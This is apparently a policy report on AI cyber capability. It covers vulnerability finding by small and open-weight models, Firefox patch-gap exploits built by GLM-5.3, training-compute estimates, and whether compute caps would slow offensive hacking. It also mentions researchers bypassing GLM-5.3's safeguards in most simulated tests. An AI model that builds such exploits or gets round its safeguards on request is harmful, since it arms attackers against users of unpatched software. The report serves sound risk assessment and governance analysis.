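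On a financial application, the Qwen model reported 49 findings, the same as GLM-5 and more than the 43 from Claude Opus 4.6. On a voting application, it reported 34, compared with 26 from Opus and 19 from GLM-5. These are raw counts, so false alarms increase them. Nohl warns that "Finding count parity is not capability parity", although he says penetration testers and a team of developers checked the quality of the findings. The Qwen model also made serious misjudgements, such as rating the exposure of ballot results as low risk when GLM-5 rated it critical.

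The Qwen model ran without human intervention, but it had considerable help beforehand. It caught three known flaws used as a check only after SRLabs fixed how the script chose files. Splitting the review into steps also raised the number of findings from Opus from 22 to 43, so the better instructions helped a larger model too. SRLabs sells code reviews, and many of its clients don't want their code sent to a cloud service, so it has a reason to favour models that can run locally.

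De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Here, Then Decide*, gave a small, 4-billion-parameter model an even narrower job. Conventional tools picked out suspicious functions in more than 4,000 C and C++ projects, and the model, trained to answer fixed questions rather than write text, ranked them for review. Stronger coding agents and people then checked the candidates and confirmed 187 memory flaws.

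By itself, the small model was poor at identifying vulnerable functions. Given one vulnerable function and one sound one, it scored the vulnerable one higher about 73 per cent of the time. When the sound function was a repaired version of the vulnerable one, that fell to about 56 per cent, barely better than chance. In a test on 75 known flaws, it ranked the relevant function among a project's top 25 candidates in 21 per cent of cases, about 1.4 times as often as a random order did. The system therefore relied heavily on conventional tools and final checks. De Wachter and colleagues, of the companies Cyrex and Deus Rex, say that the scaffold's design matters more than the model's size, but acknowledge that they didn't compare models of different sizes.

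The most ambitious test was a hunt for unknown flaws in Windows. In *To the Frontier and Back Again*, McIntosh (2026) reports starting with Claude Opus 4.8, which had to work from decompiled code, a reconstruction of the source from the finished program. The agent found and confirmed the first flaw in 76 minutes, including about an hour spent setting up its tools. The hunt also produced a second flaw, and Microsoft has since patched both.

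McIntosh then repeated the hunt with open-weight models. GLM found a flaw unaided, most of the others needed a nudge from him, and most built a working demonstration. This test is harder than recognising a flaw in a chosen function, but the result doesn't apply straightforwardly to small models because GLM's recent versions are very large. McIntosh also already knew the answer, so it is hard to judge how much he gave away in his nudges. He had recently joined Umbriel, a company that works on AI and security.

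### What the dispute settled for each task

The dispute settled more about recognising flaws than about anything else. Several small models can recognise a simple memory flaw in a function they are shown, so Mythos Preview was not the only model that could do this. The small models are unreliable on subtle flaws like the one in OpenBSD, and some can't tell vulnerable code from its repaired version.

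AISLE's scan showed that a small model can search a large codebase and find unknown bugs if a scaffold covers every file and someone checks the best candidates. How the small model compares with Mythos Preview at this is still open, because nobody in the dispute ran the test needed to settle it. That would require running both models on the same unfamiliar code with the same budget, including the cost of checking, and counting missed flaws as well as false alarms.

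Fort does not claim that the small models match Mythos Preview at exploitation, and argues that defenders can fix a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. But exploitation also helps with finding flaws. Epoch AI attributes part of Mythos Preview's low false-alarm rate to its skill at building exploits, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

Mythos Preview was not alone in its exploitation skill for long. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported in September that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could build complete exploits by itself. The paper comes from Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but a US government assessment had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, has 753 billion parameters, so this is evidence that the skill spread to downloadable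 models, but not evidence that it spread to small ones.

The dispute settled nothing about intrusion, since none of these tests asked a model to move through a network.

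## How much training compute did cyber-capable models take?

Outsiders can estimate the training compute of many open-weight models because their developers publish the necessary figures. Two leading ones, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, took about 7 × 10^24 and 10 × 10^24 FLOP to train, not counting reinforcement learning. The training compute of most closed models, including Claude Mythos Preview, is secret. In 2026, testers found that open-weight models were about four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks.

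### Estimates for each model

The usual estimate, C ≈ 6 × N × D, needs only the number of active parameters (N) and training tokens (D). *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Z.ai, gives 744 billion total parameters, 40 billion of them active. It also gives 28.5 trillion tokens for all stages of training the base model. GLM-5 therefore took

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (28.5 × 10^12) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

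DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

Using total instead of active parameters would make GLM-5's figure about 19 times too high.

Figures marked "calculated" in the table come from applying this rule to numbers the developer published. Those marked "estimate" come from Epoch AI and include its confidence label. Where the number of training tokens is unknown, the table gives compute per trillion tokens.

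| Model | Where it was used | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | AI Cyber Challenge | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Patching agent in the later analysis of that contest | undisclosed | undisclosed | 3.3 × 10^25 | estimate, "likely" |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Big Sleep's first SQLite flaw | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | – |
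| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's zero-days and exploits | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | – |
| GPT-4 | XBOW's early agent | undisclosed | undisclosed | 2.1 × 10^25 | estimate, "likely" |
| GPT-5 | ARTEMIS | undisclosed | undisclosed | 6.6 × 10^25 | estimate, "speculative" |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | AISI's tests | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | calculated |
| GLM-5 | Base of GLM-5.1 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | calculated |
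| GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 | Exploit tests | unknown | unknown | at least 6.8 × 10^24 | assumes the same base |
| gpt-oss-120b | AISLE's tests; teacher of Antares | 5.1 billion | undisclosed | 4.9 × 10^24 | estimate, "confident" |
| Kimi K2 | AISLE's first test | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | calculated |
| Kimi K3 | Exploit and range tests | 104 billion | unknown | 6.2 × 10^23 per trillion tokens | partly calculated |
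| Qwen3.5-27B | VulnGym | 27 billion | unknown | 1.6 × 10^23 per trillion tokens | partly calculated |
| Granite 4.0 | Base of Antares-3B | 3 billion | unknown | 1.8 × 10^22 per trillion tokens | partly calculated |

The Kimi K2 figures come from *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *Kimi K3*, the company's data sheet for the newer model, gives the model's size but not the number of tokens it was trained on. Training K3 would have taken about 10^25 FLOP if it used as many tokens as K2, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP if it used as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

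The figure for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 is the least certain in the table. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion total parameters, very close to GLM-5's 744 billion, which suggests that it is the same base model with more training. The evidence that GLM-5.3 also uses this base model is weaker.

Qwen3.5-27B's training compute can be roughly estimated from that of Qwen3-235B, an older model from the same developer with 22 billion active parameters. Epoch AI estimates that Qwen3-235B took 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies about 36 trillion training tokens by the 6ND rule. Training Qwen3.5-27B on the same number of tokens would take 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, almost as much as GLM-5 took. But GLM-5 has about 28 times as many total parameters and needs a server to run, while a 27-billion-parameter model can fit on a consumer graphics card.

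OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also took a lot of compute for a model that uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token. Under the 6ND rule, Epoch AI's estimate of 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP would imply about 160 trillion training tokens, several times more than any developer in the table reports. Epoch AI presumably used another method, perhaps one that also counts later training.

Antares-3B is the only clearly low-compute model in the table. Its base model would have taken between 2.7 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train on 15 to 36 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of GLM-5's figure. But gpt-oss-120b, which generated Antares-3B's worked examples, took at least seven times as much compute to train as the base model.

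### What the rule leaves out

The 6ND rule covers a model's basic training on text and code. It omits reinforcement learning, which may matter more for cyber skill. Z.ai put GLM-5 through three rounds of it, for reasoning, agent work and general behaviour, but the *GLM-5* paper gives a token count only for the base model.

Reinforcement learning is expensive because the model has to write its own training material. Generating a token takes about 2 × N operations and learning from it about 6 × N, or 8 × N in total. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot AI created 51.2 million sandboxes, sealed environments where the model can run programs, during K3's training and evaluation. Suppose each held one attempt of 50,000 tokens, an invented figure, and the model learned from all of them. That would take

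8 × (104 × 10^9) × (51.2 × 10^6 × 50,000) ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP,

or 10 to 20 per cent of K3's likely basic training. Longer attempts would raise the share in proportion.

The GLM models show how much post-training can add. noze's *GLM-5.3* gives their scores from the public leaderboard for CyberGym, a test in which an agent must trigger a known flaw from a description. Running in Claude Code, GLM-4.7 scored 23.5 per cent, GLM-5 scored 43.2 and GLM-5.1 scored 68.7. Estimated pretraining compute rose from 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP for GLM-4.7 to 6.8 × 10^24 for GLM-5. Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* points out that GLM-5.1 has the same base model as GLM-5. The gain between those two, the larger of the pair, therefore needed no new pretraining, and it came less than two months after GLM-5's release.

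Z.ai submitted those scores itself, and it may have trained GLM-5.1 on very similar tasks. Scores on this test also vary with the set-up. Yang and colleagues set a one-hour limit, and the newer GLM-5.2 scored only 43.3 per cent. But in Iozzo's own bug-finding tests, GLM-5.1 matched Anthropic's Opus "across the board", and he too concluded that later training mattered more than architecture.

Comparisons between developers also show that basic training compute is a poor guide to capability. GPT-4 took about three times as much compute as GLM-5 by these estimates, but it dates from 2023 and has long been obsolete for this work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took more than GLM-5 but did worse than GLM-5.2 in AISI's cyber tests. xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index of general capability, at 147 and 146. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 120 times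 the 4.2 × 10^24 it estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2, though it calls the Grok figure speculative.

Better methods explain part of this. Moonshot AI claims that K3's design improved "scaling efficiency" by about 2.5 times over K2, which presumably means reaching the same performance with 2.5 times less compute. If so, training with 10^25 FLOP using K3's design would match training with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP using K2's. The same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, so compute figures from different years are not directly comparable.

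### How far open-weight models trail

The training compute of most closed models is unknown, so the best way to compare them with open models is by time lag. Testers find the closed model that an open model matches in capability and count the months between their releases.

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow security tasks, which ranged from exercises for people with no security experience to problems for experts. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months older, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

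On AISI's ranges, which test whole intrusions, the open models were further behind. In "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled, so overall it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a leading cyber model even then.

AISI therefore estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gives the range result less weight because it has few ranges. The narrow tasks also have limited coverage of the highest difficulty, with only 8 of the 70 at expert level. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

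The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a range attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro at $0.28.

Low prices make up for some of the lag. Albert Ziegler, head of AI at XBOW, said that an operator can afford to give cheaper models more time, and that they then "leapfrog the big frontier model" (Johnson, 2026, *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*). He said this did not work half a year earlier because open models would get lost on long tasks. That is consistent with how repeated attempts work, since they help only once a model has some chance of success. XBOW sells a scaffold that can use any model, so it benefits if buyers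 believe his claim.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result with different tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combined several cyber benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, so that models can be compared even if they were given different tests. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model 400 points ahead solves about 91 per cent of the tasks that the other model has an even chance of solving. GLM-5.2 scored level with Opus 4.6, which again puts it about four months behind.

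GLM-5.2 was much further from the newest closed models. The table shows the percentage of exploitation milestones reached on ExploitBench and the percentage of puzzles solved in CAISI's own set of hard hacking challenges.

| Model | ExploitBench | Hacking challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |

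When the ability of frontier models has just jumped, a lag of only months can mean a large gap in ability. AISI and CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to models that predate Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would make the same jump.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average and finished it in one attempt out of ten. Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish it, only about three months before K3's release. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 in the same round, but it never managed to run its own code on any of the 41 flaws. The best US models did so on 20 of them on average. K3 was therefore closer to the frontier on an easy intrusion than on hard exploitation.

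Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the same pattern. K3 was more reliable than earlier open models on long attacks, including a set that GLM-5.2 had failed entirely. However, it had no verified successes on the harder FrontierCyber challenges.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it came third on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a weaker result from October, when GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch's cyber index but only matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Both results can be right, because the index combines many benchmarks and a model may be unusually strong on one.

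Open models seem to lag further behind on cyber tasks than on general capability, where Epoch AI's index shows an average lag of four months since January 2026. All these figures measure the lag from public release. If a company uses a model internally for months before releasing it, open models are further behind the best existing models than behind the best released ones.

### Turning Firefox fixes into exploits

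Benchmarks such as ExploitBench use old flaws in prepared software. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI on a current product. Developers of open-source software often publish the code that fixes a flaw before users receive the update. During that interval, called the patch gap, anyone who can work out the flaw from the fix can attack users who still have the old version.

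The researchers gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to attack each of six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The model used only information that was public when each version came out, and it succeeded against all six. Each exploit was a web page that could read a file from the computer of anyone who visited it. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each success cost about $1,000 in compute.

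The $1,000 excludes the cost of learning how to do it. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, which is at least about $17,000 for each of six versions. An attacker starting from nothing would have to pay for some of that preparation once, but each further attack would be cheap.

Similar attempts on Chrome failed after another $100,000 or so of compute. The Firefox results also depended partly on a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, fixed after the researchers reported it, so future attacks of this kind should be harder. Even so, the results are much stronger evidence about exploitation than a benchmark score, because the target was a current browser with its protections in place. They are weaker evidence about finding flaws without a published fix, because a fix reveals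 a lot about the flaw it corrects.

If GLM-5.3 shares GLM-5's base model, the pretraining behind these exploits took about a third of the compute Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Reinforcement learning added to that, but nobody outside Z.ai knows how much.

Ament and colleagues called the task a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other provider refused or blocked it. The researchers thought Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in November, might be even better at this kind of work.

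### The hardware needed to run them

Someone who wants to run a model privately needs enough fast memory to hold all its parameters. The amount is roughly

gigabytes = total parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8.

Developers often store parameters with fewer bits to save memory, though this can reduce quality. The table shows the formula's results for several models, excluding the extra memory needed for the text being processed.

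| Model | Total parameters | Bits per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1,400 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 8 | 753 GB |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 billion | 4 | 160 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 4 | 60 GB |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 4 | 14 GB |
| Antares-3B | 3 billion | 16 | 6 GB |

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 data-centre processors. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so GLM-5.2 needs at least six of them. A standard server holds eight, which is too few for the normal version of Kimi K3, but *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* describes a more compressed version that runs on eight H200s. This much compression may weaken the model, so the results from UK AISI and CAISI might not carry over to the compressed version.

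A server of this kind costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which a government or a successful criminal group can afford. Others can rent one by the hour, or pay a hosting company for each token, as AISI did. Needing a data-centre server is a real obstacle only for someone who has little money and wants complete privacy.

Lighter models need less hardware to run. The blogger jyn estimates in *a year to fix security* that hardware for running one of the GLM Flash models at home costs roughly $5,000 to $15,000. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of the full GLM-5.3 because of the cyber risk, then released those of GLM-5.3 Flash under a licence with few restrictions. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the general performance of frontier models within a year. If that holds for exploitation, someone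 could run a model with Mythos Preview's skills on a gaming computer by about spring 2027. But the lag has been longer on cyber tasks than on general performance, and small models have been weakest at exploitation.

### Did distillation from American models close the gap?

Some Americans say Chinese developers stay close behind by training on the outputs of American models. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports.

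The Decoder argues that K3's test results fit the accusation. K3 came close to the leading models on general benchmarks but was far behind at exploitation. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for attacks, so anyone collecting Fable's answers would get plenty of ordinary programming but very little exploit work. A model trained on those answers would be weak at exploitation but strong elsewhere, as K3 was.

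This is suggestive, but the same pattern has other possible explanations. Exploitation is among the hardest of these skills, so a model that is slightly behind in general could be far behind at exploitation even if distillation played no part. Moonshot AI's own analysis of K3's failed exploits, summarised in *Kimi K3*, found that the model got stuck in fruitless debugging, chose poor strategies, submitted untested work and failed to finish attacks it had nearly completed. Most of these are general weaknesses in long tasks. GLM-5.3 also weakens the argument, because it could build complete exploits just a month after K3's release. If filters keep such work out of American models' answers, Z.ai must have developed that skill by some means other than distilling those answers.

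The Chinese developers' technical reports describe a different kind of distillation. DeepSeek trained separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then trained a single model to imitate them all. Moonshot AI did much the same with nine teacher models, which *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes as built in-house. Neither account rules out that the in-house teachers had learned from the outputs of American models.

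Bank of America analysts quoted by Tom's Hardware attribute K3's gains to large-scale basic training and a better architecture. K3's size supports this explanation, since it has about three times as many active parameters as K2. Timing also limits how much the outputs of American models could have contributed. GPT-5.5 came out less than two months before GLM-5.2, and Fable 5 only weeks before K3, so both probably came too late to shape anything but the final stages of training. Those stages matter a great deal, though, as the jump from GLM-5 to GLM-5.1 shows, and earlier American models could have contributed for longer.

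On balance, distillation from American models may well have shortened the lag, but the public evidence can't show by how many months. Compute figures can't settle it either, because distillation barely affects them. Training GLM-5 on 10 billion tokens of another model's answers would take

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^9) = 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP,

less than a two-thousandth of its basic training. If American answers supplied much of GLM-5.2's skill, then 7 × 10^24 FLOP was enough to follow a stronger model but might not have been enough to get there first.

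## Would a cap on training compute slow offensive cyber capability?

A cap on training compute would probably delay further advances in exploitation and intrusion, but it would do little about models that people have already downloaded. On current estimates, if a new capability needs ten times the compute that a cap allows, better methods would bring it under the cap in seven months to about three years. The best-known compute limits in law do not prohibit training runs that exceed them.

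### Limits in law and in treaty proposals

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer may still train and sell the model, but it must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). A developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

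The Commission uses a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that figure when the guidelines came out in 2025.

The 10^25 threshold dates from 2023. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass it, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments. Ansari cites one group of researchers who recommend raising it to 10^26.

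California's SB 53 already uses a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers of models above that threshold have to publish safety information and report serious incidents. The law is concerned with catastrophic risks, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A 2023 US executive order also required developers to report large training runs, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025.

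Some proposed treaties would actually cap training compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of a worldwide moratorium. The most detailed recent draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. Models that existed before the agreement could receive up to 10^23 FLOP of further training.

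Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low. Some of the best open-weight models of 2025 were only slightly above it, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and they expected better methods to make models more capable at any given level of compute. They aim to prevent AI that far surpasses people at all cognitive tasks, and the treaty could achieve that while still leaving attackers with capable models.

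### Caps from 10^26 to 10^23

For each cap, the table shows the best documented results from models that were probably trained with less compute than the cap allows. Compute here includes a model's own training but not the training of any teacher model.

| Cap (FLOP) | Recognition | Search | Exploitation | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Strong | Strong | Current versions of Firefox (GLM-5.3) | "The Last Ones", once in ten attempts (Kimi K3) |
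| 10^25 | Strong | Strong | Current versions of Firefox (GLM-5.3, probably) | Part of "The Last Ones" (GLM-5.2, probably) |
| 10^24 | Good on single functions (VulnLLM-R, near the line) | Good on small codebases (Antares-3B) | None on well-defended software | Full control of one Linux machine (4-billion-parameter Qwen3) |
| 10^23 | Little evidence | Weak (Antares-350M) | None by a language model | None |

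A cap of 10^26 FLOP would affect almost none of the models whose training compute is known. Grok 4 probably exceeds it, but none of the leading cyber results came from that model. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra may also exceed it. If they do, the cap would have prevented or delayed Mythos Preview's exploits and the takeover of AISI's hardened "Zero Energy" network. Otherwise, it would not have affected any of the leading cyber results so far.

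A cap at 10^25 would rule out GPT-5, which ran one version of ARTEMIS, and probably Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 is the important case because it built the Firefox exploits. If it shares GLM-5's base model, its basic training took 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, leaving about 3.2 × 10^24 for everything afterwards. With 40 billion active parameters, reinforcement learning takes about 8 × 40 × 10^9 operations per token, so that allowance covers

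3.2 × 10^24 / (3.2 × 10^11) = 10^13 tokens,

or 200 million attempts of 50,000 tokens each. Z.ai has not disclosed how much it used, but it could easily have stayed within that. A cap at the EU's line would therefore probably have allowed the Firefox attacks. It would have had more effect on intrusion, since GLM-5.2 stalled partway through "The Last Ones".

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have a much larger effect, ruling out GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120b and probably Qwen3.5-27B. The small specialised models would remain. Training on 15 to 36 trillion tokens takes 4 × 10^23 to 9 × 10^23 FLOP for a 4-billion-parameter model, and 6 × 10^23 to 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for VulnLLM-R's 7-billion-parameter base. These models can recognise flaws, do some narrow searching and carry out one step of an intrusion. But the teacher models for two of them, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1, were both above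 the cap.

A cap at 10^23 FLOP would rule out even Antares-3B's base model. Antares-350M would fall under the cap, at roughly 3 × 10^22 to 8 × 10^22 FLOP, but it scored only 0.135 at finding vulnerable files. Older tools such as fuzzers need no training, so no cap would affect them.

The lower caps would also stop a lot of harmless work. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. A cap at 10^23 would ban most new general-purpose models, because that is the EU's threshold for calling a model general-purpose.

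### Arguments for a cap

The largest jumps in capability came with new frontier models, Mythos Preview in exploitation and GPT-6 Astra in intrusion. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) reports that frontier training compute was meanwhile growing four- to fivefold a year. If that growth produced much of the improvement, a cap would have slowed progress.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) places 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held fixed, better methods would have added about 0.3 units a year. On those figures, capping training compute at the current frontier level would cut the rate of improvement by a little under half.

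The estimate for fixed compute ranges widely, from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the reduction could be anywhere from a tenth to four-fifths. The scale measures general capability rather than hacking, but it is still relevant because Anthropic and AISI both describe hacking skill as a by-product of general gains in coding and autonomy.

A developer can produce a model with dangerous cyber capability without trying to, and testing reveals the danger only once the model exists. This is a reason to prefer a general cap on training compute to rules about cyber training. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they note that nobody can reliably predict them before training. A cap can limit compute instead because compute can be estimated in advance.

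A general cap would also deprive small specialised models of stronger teachers to learn from.

### Arguments against a cap

A cap on new training would not affect GLM-5.3, whose weights are already public. The model's safeguards are not an adequate substitute for a cap, since Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, used simple techniques to bypass them in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests.

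A cap on training compute also wouldn't cover running a model. The MIRI draft treaty would require monitoring only for clusters with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which have 1,280 GB of memory in total. GLM-5.2 needs about 753 GB, so it would fit on a cluster that doesn't require monitoring. Scher and colleagues accept that they cannot stop people from using published models, and aim instead to stop large modifications to those models.

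Their limit on modifications, 10^23 FLOP, is generous for this purpose. On a model with 40 billion active parameters, it allows reinforcement learning on about 300 billion tokens, or 6 million attempts of 50,000 tokens each. The CTF-Dojo training on hacking puzzles used about 1/16,000 of that limit. A stricter limit would constrain reinforcement learning more than imitation, which can work with a few hundred good examples. Supporters of a cap can answer that further training has often produced only modest gains, as OpenAI found with gpt-oss-120b.

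*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores as 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3, which came out about two months later. If both have the same base model, further training more than doubled the score. Newer models also don't always take more compute to train. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a finding that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on further training of a smaller model. A cap that counts all of a model's training would include this further training, but the cap would have to be low to restrict it.

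A cap would restrict defenders too, since the models that build exploits also find flaws for maintainers to fix. Attackers would keep GLM-5.3 while defenders waited longer for something better. But defenders would also keep the models they have, including closed ones stronger than GLM-5.3, which weakens this objection to a cap.

Some people doubt that a delay is worth much. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in autumn 2026 that if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, attacks would have accelerated but the world would have been "more or less fine". A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by his view but admits that he is nervous about it and that "fine" understates the disruption for anyone who wasn't expecting it. He is right that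 an exploit is only one step in a harmful attack. But he was judging the first weeks after GLM-5.3's release, and attackers may take longer to build new tools into their operations.

### How long would a cap hold?

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, so a fixed cap becomes less restrictive every year. Suppose a capability takes C0 FLOP today, and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it takes C0 / r^t. The capability becomes possible under the cap when this equals Ccap, which gives

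t = ln(C0 / Ccap) / ln(r).

If the capability requires ten times the training compute the cap allows and r is 3, the delay is ln(10) / ln(3) ≈ 2.1 years. If r is 10, the delay is one year.

| Yearly efficiency gain, r | Tenfold gap | Hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.23 | 2.9 years | 5.7 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 1.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 20 | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |
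| 60 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

All these values of r come from published estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates in which the requirement halves every six to eight months, so r is about 3 to 4. Ho and colleagues give a central estimate of 6 and a range of 1 to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of 10 once later training is included, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. For a tenfold gap, that interval implies a delay of seven months to 3.3 years.

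Estimates of catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls, are higher still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that set a new record for reaching a given capability with the least compute. It finds that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 16 and 60 each year, depending on how it averages the results, and forecasts a factor of about 20 for the following year. Catch-up progress is arguably the better measure for a cap, because the question is how soon someone can reproduce an existing skill with little compute. But the estimate includes gains from distillation, which needs a stronger model to copy.

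Supporters of a cap can reply that r would fall under one. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If many improvements work better at larger scale, some of the measured progress came from growing compute and would stop if compute stopped growing. The experiment leads to an estimate that efficiency grows by a factor of 2.23 a year for models trained with around 10^23 FLOP. Better data, the other main source of gains, also often comes from larger models.

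This reply is partly convincing, but the experiment used no more than 10^18 FLOP, so applying it to 10^23 requires extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Opponents can add that existing models would remain available as teachers, and that progress can come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute requirements by a factor of 7.2, which would close most of a tenfold gap at once.

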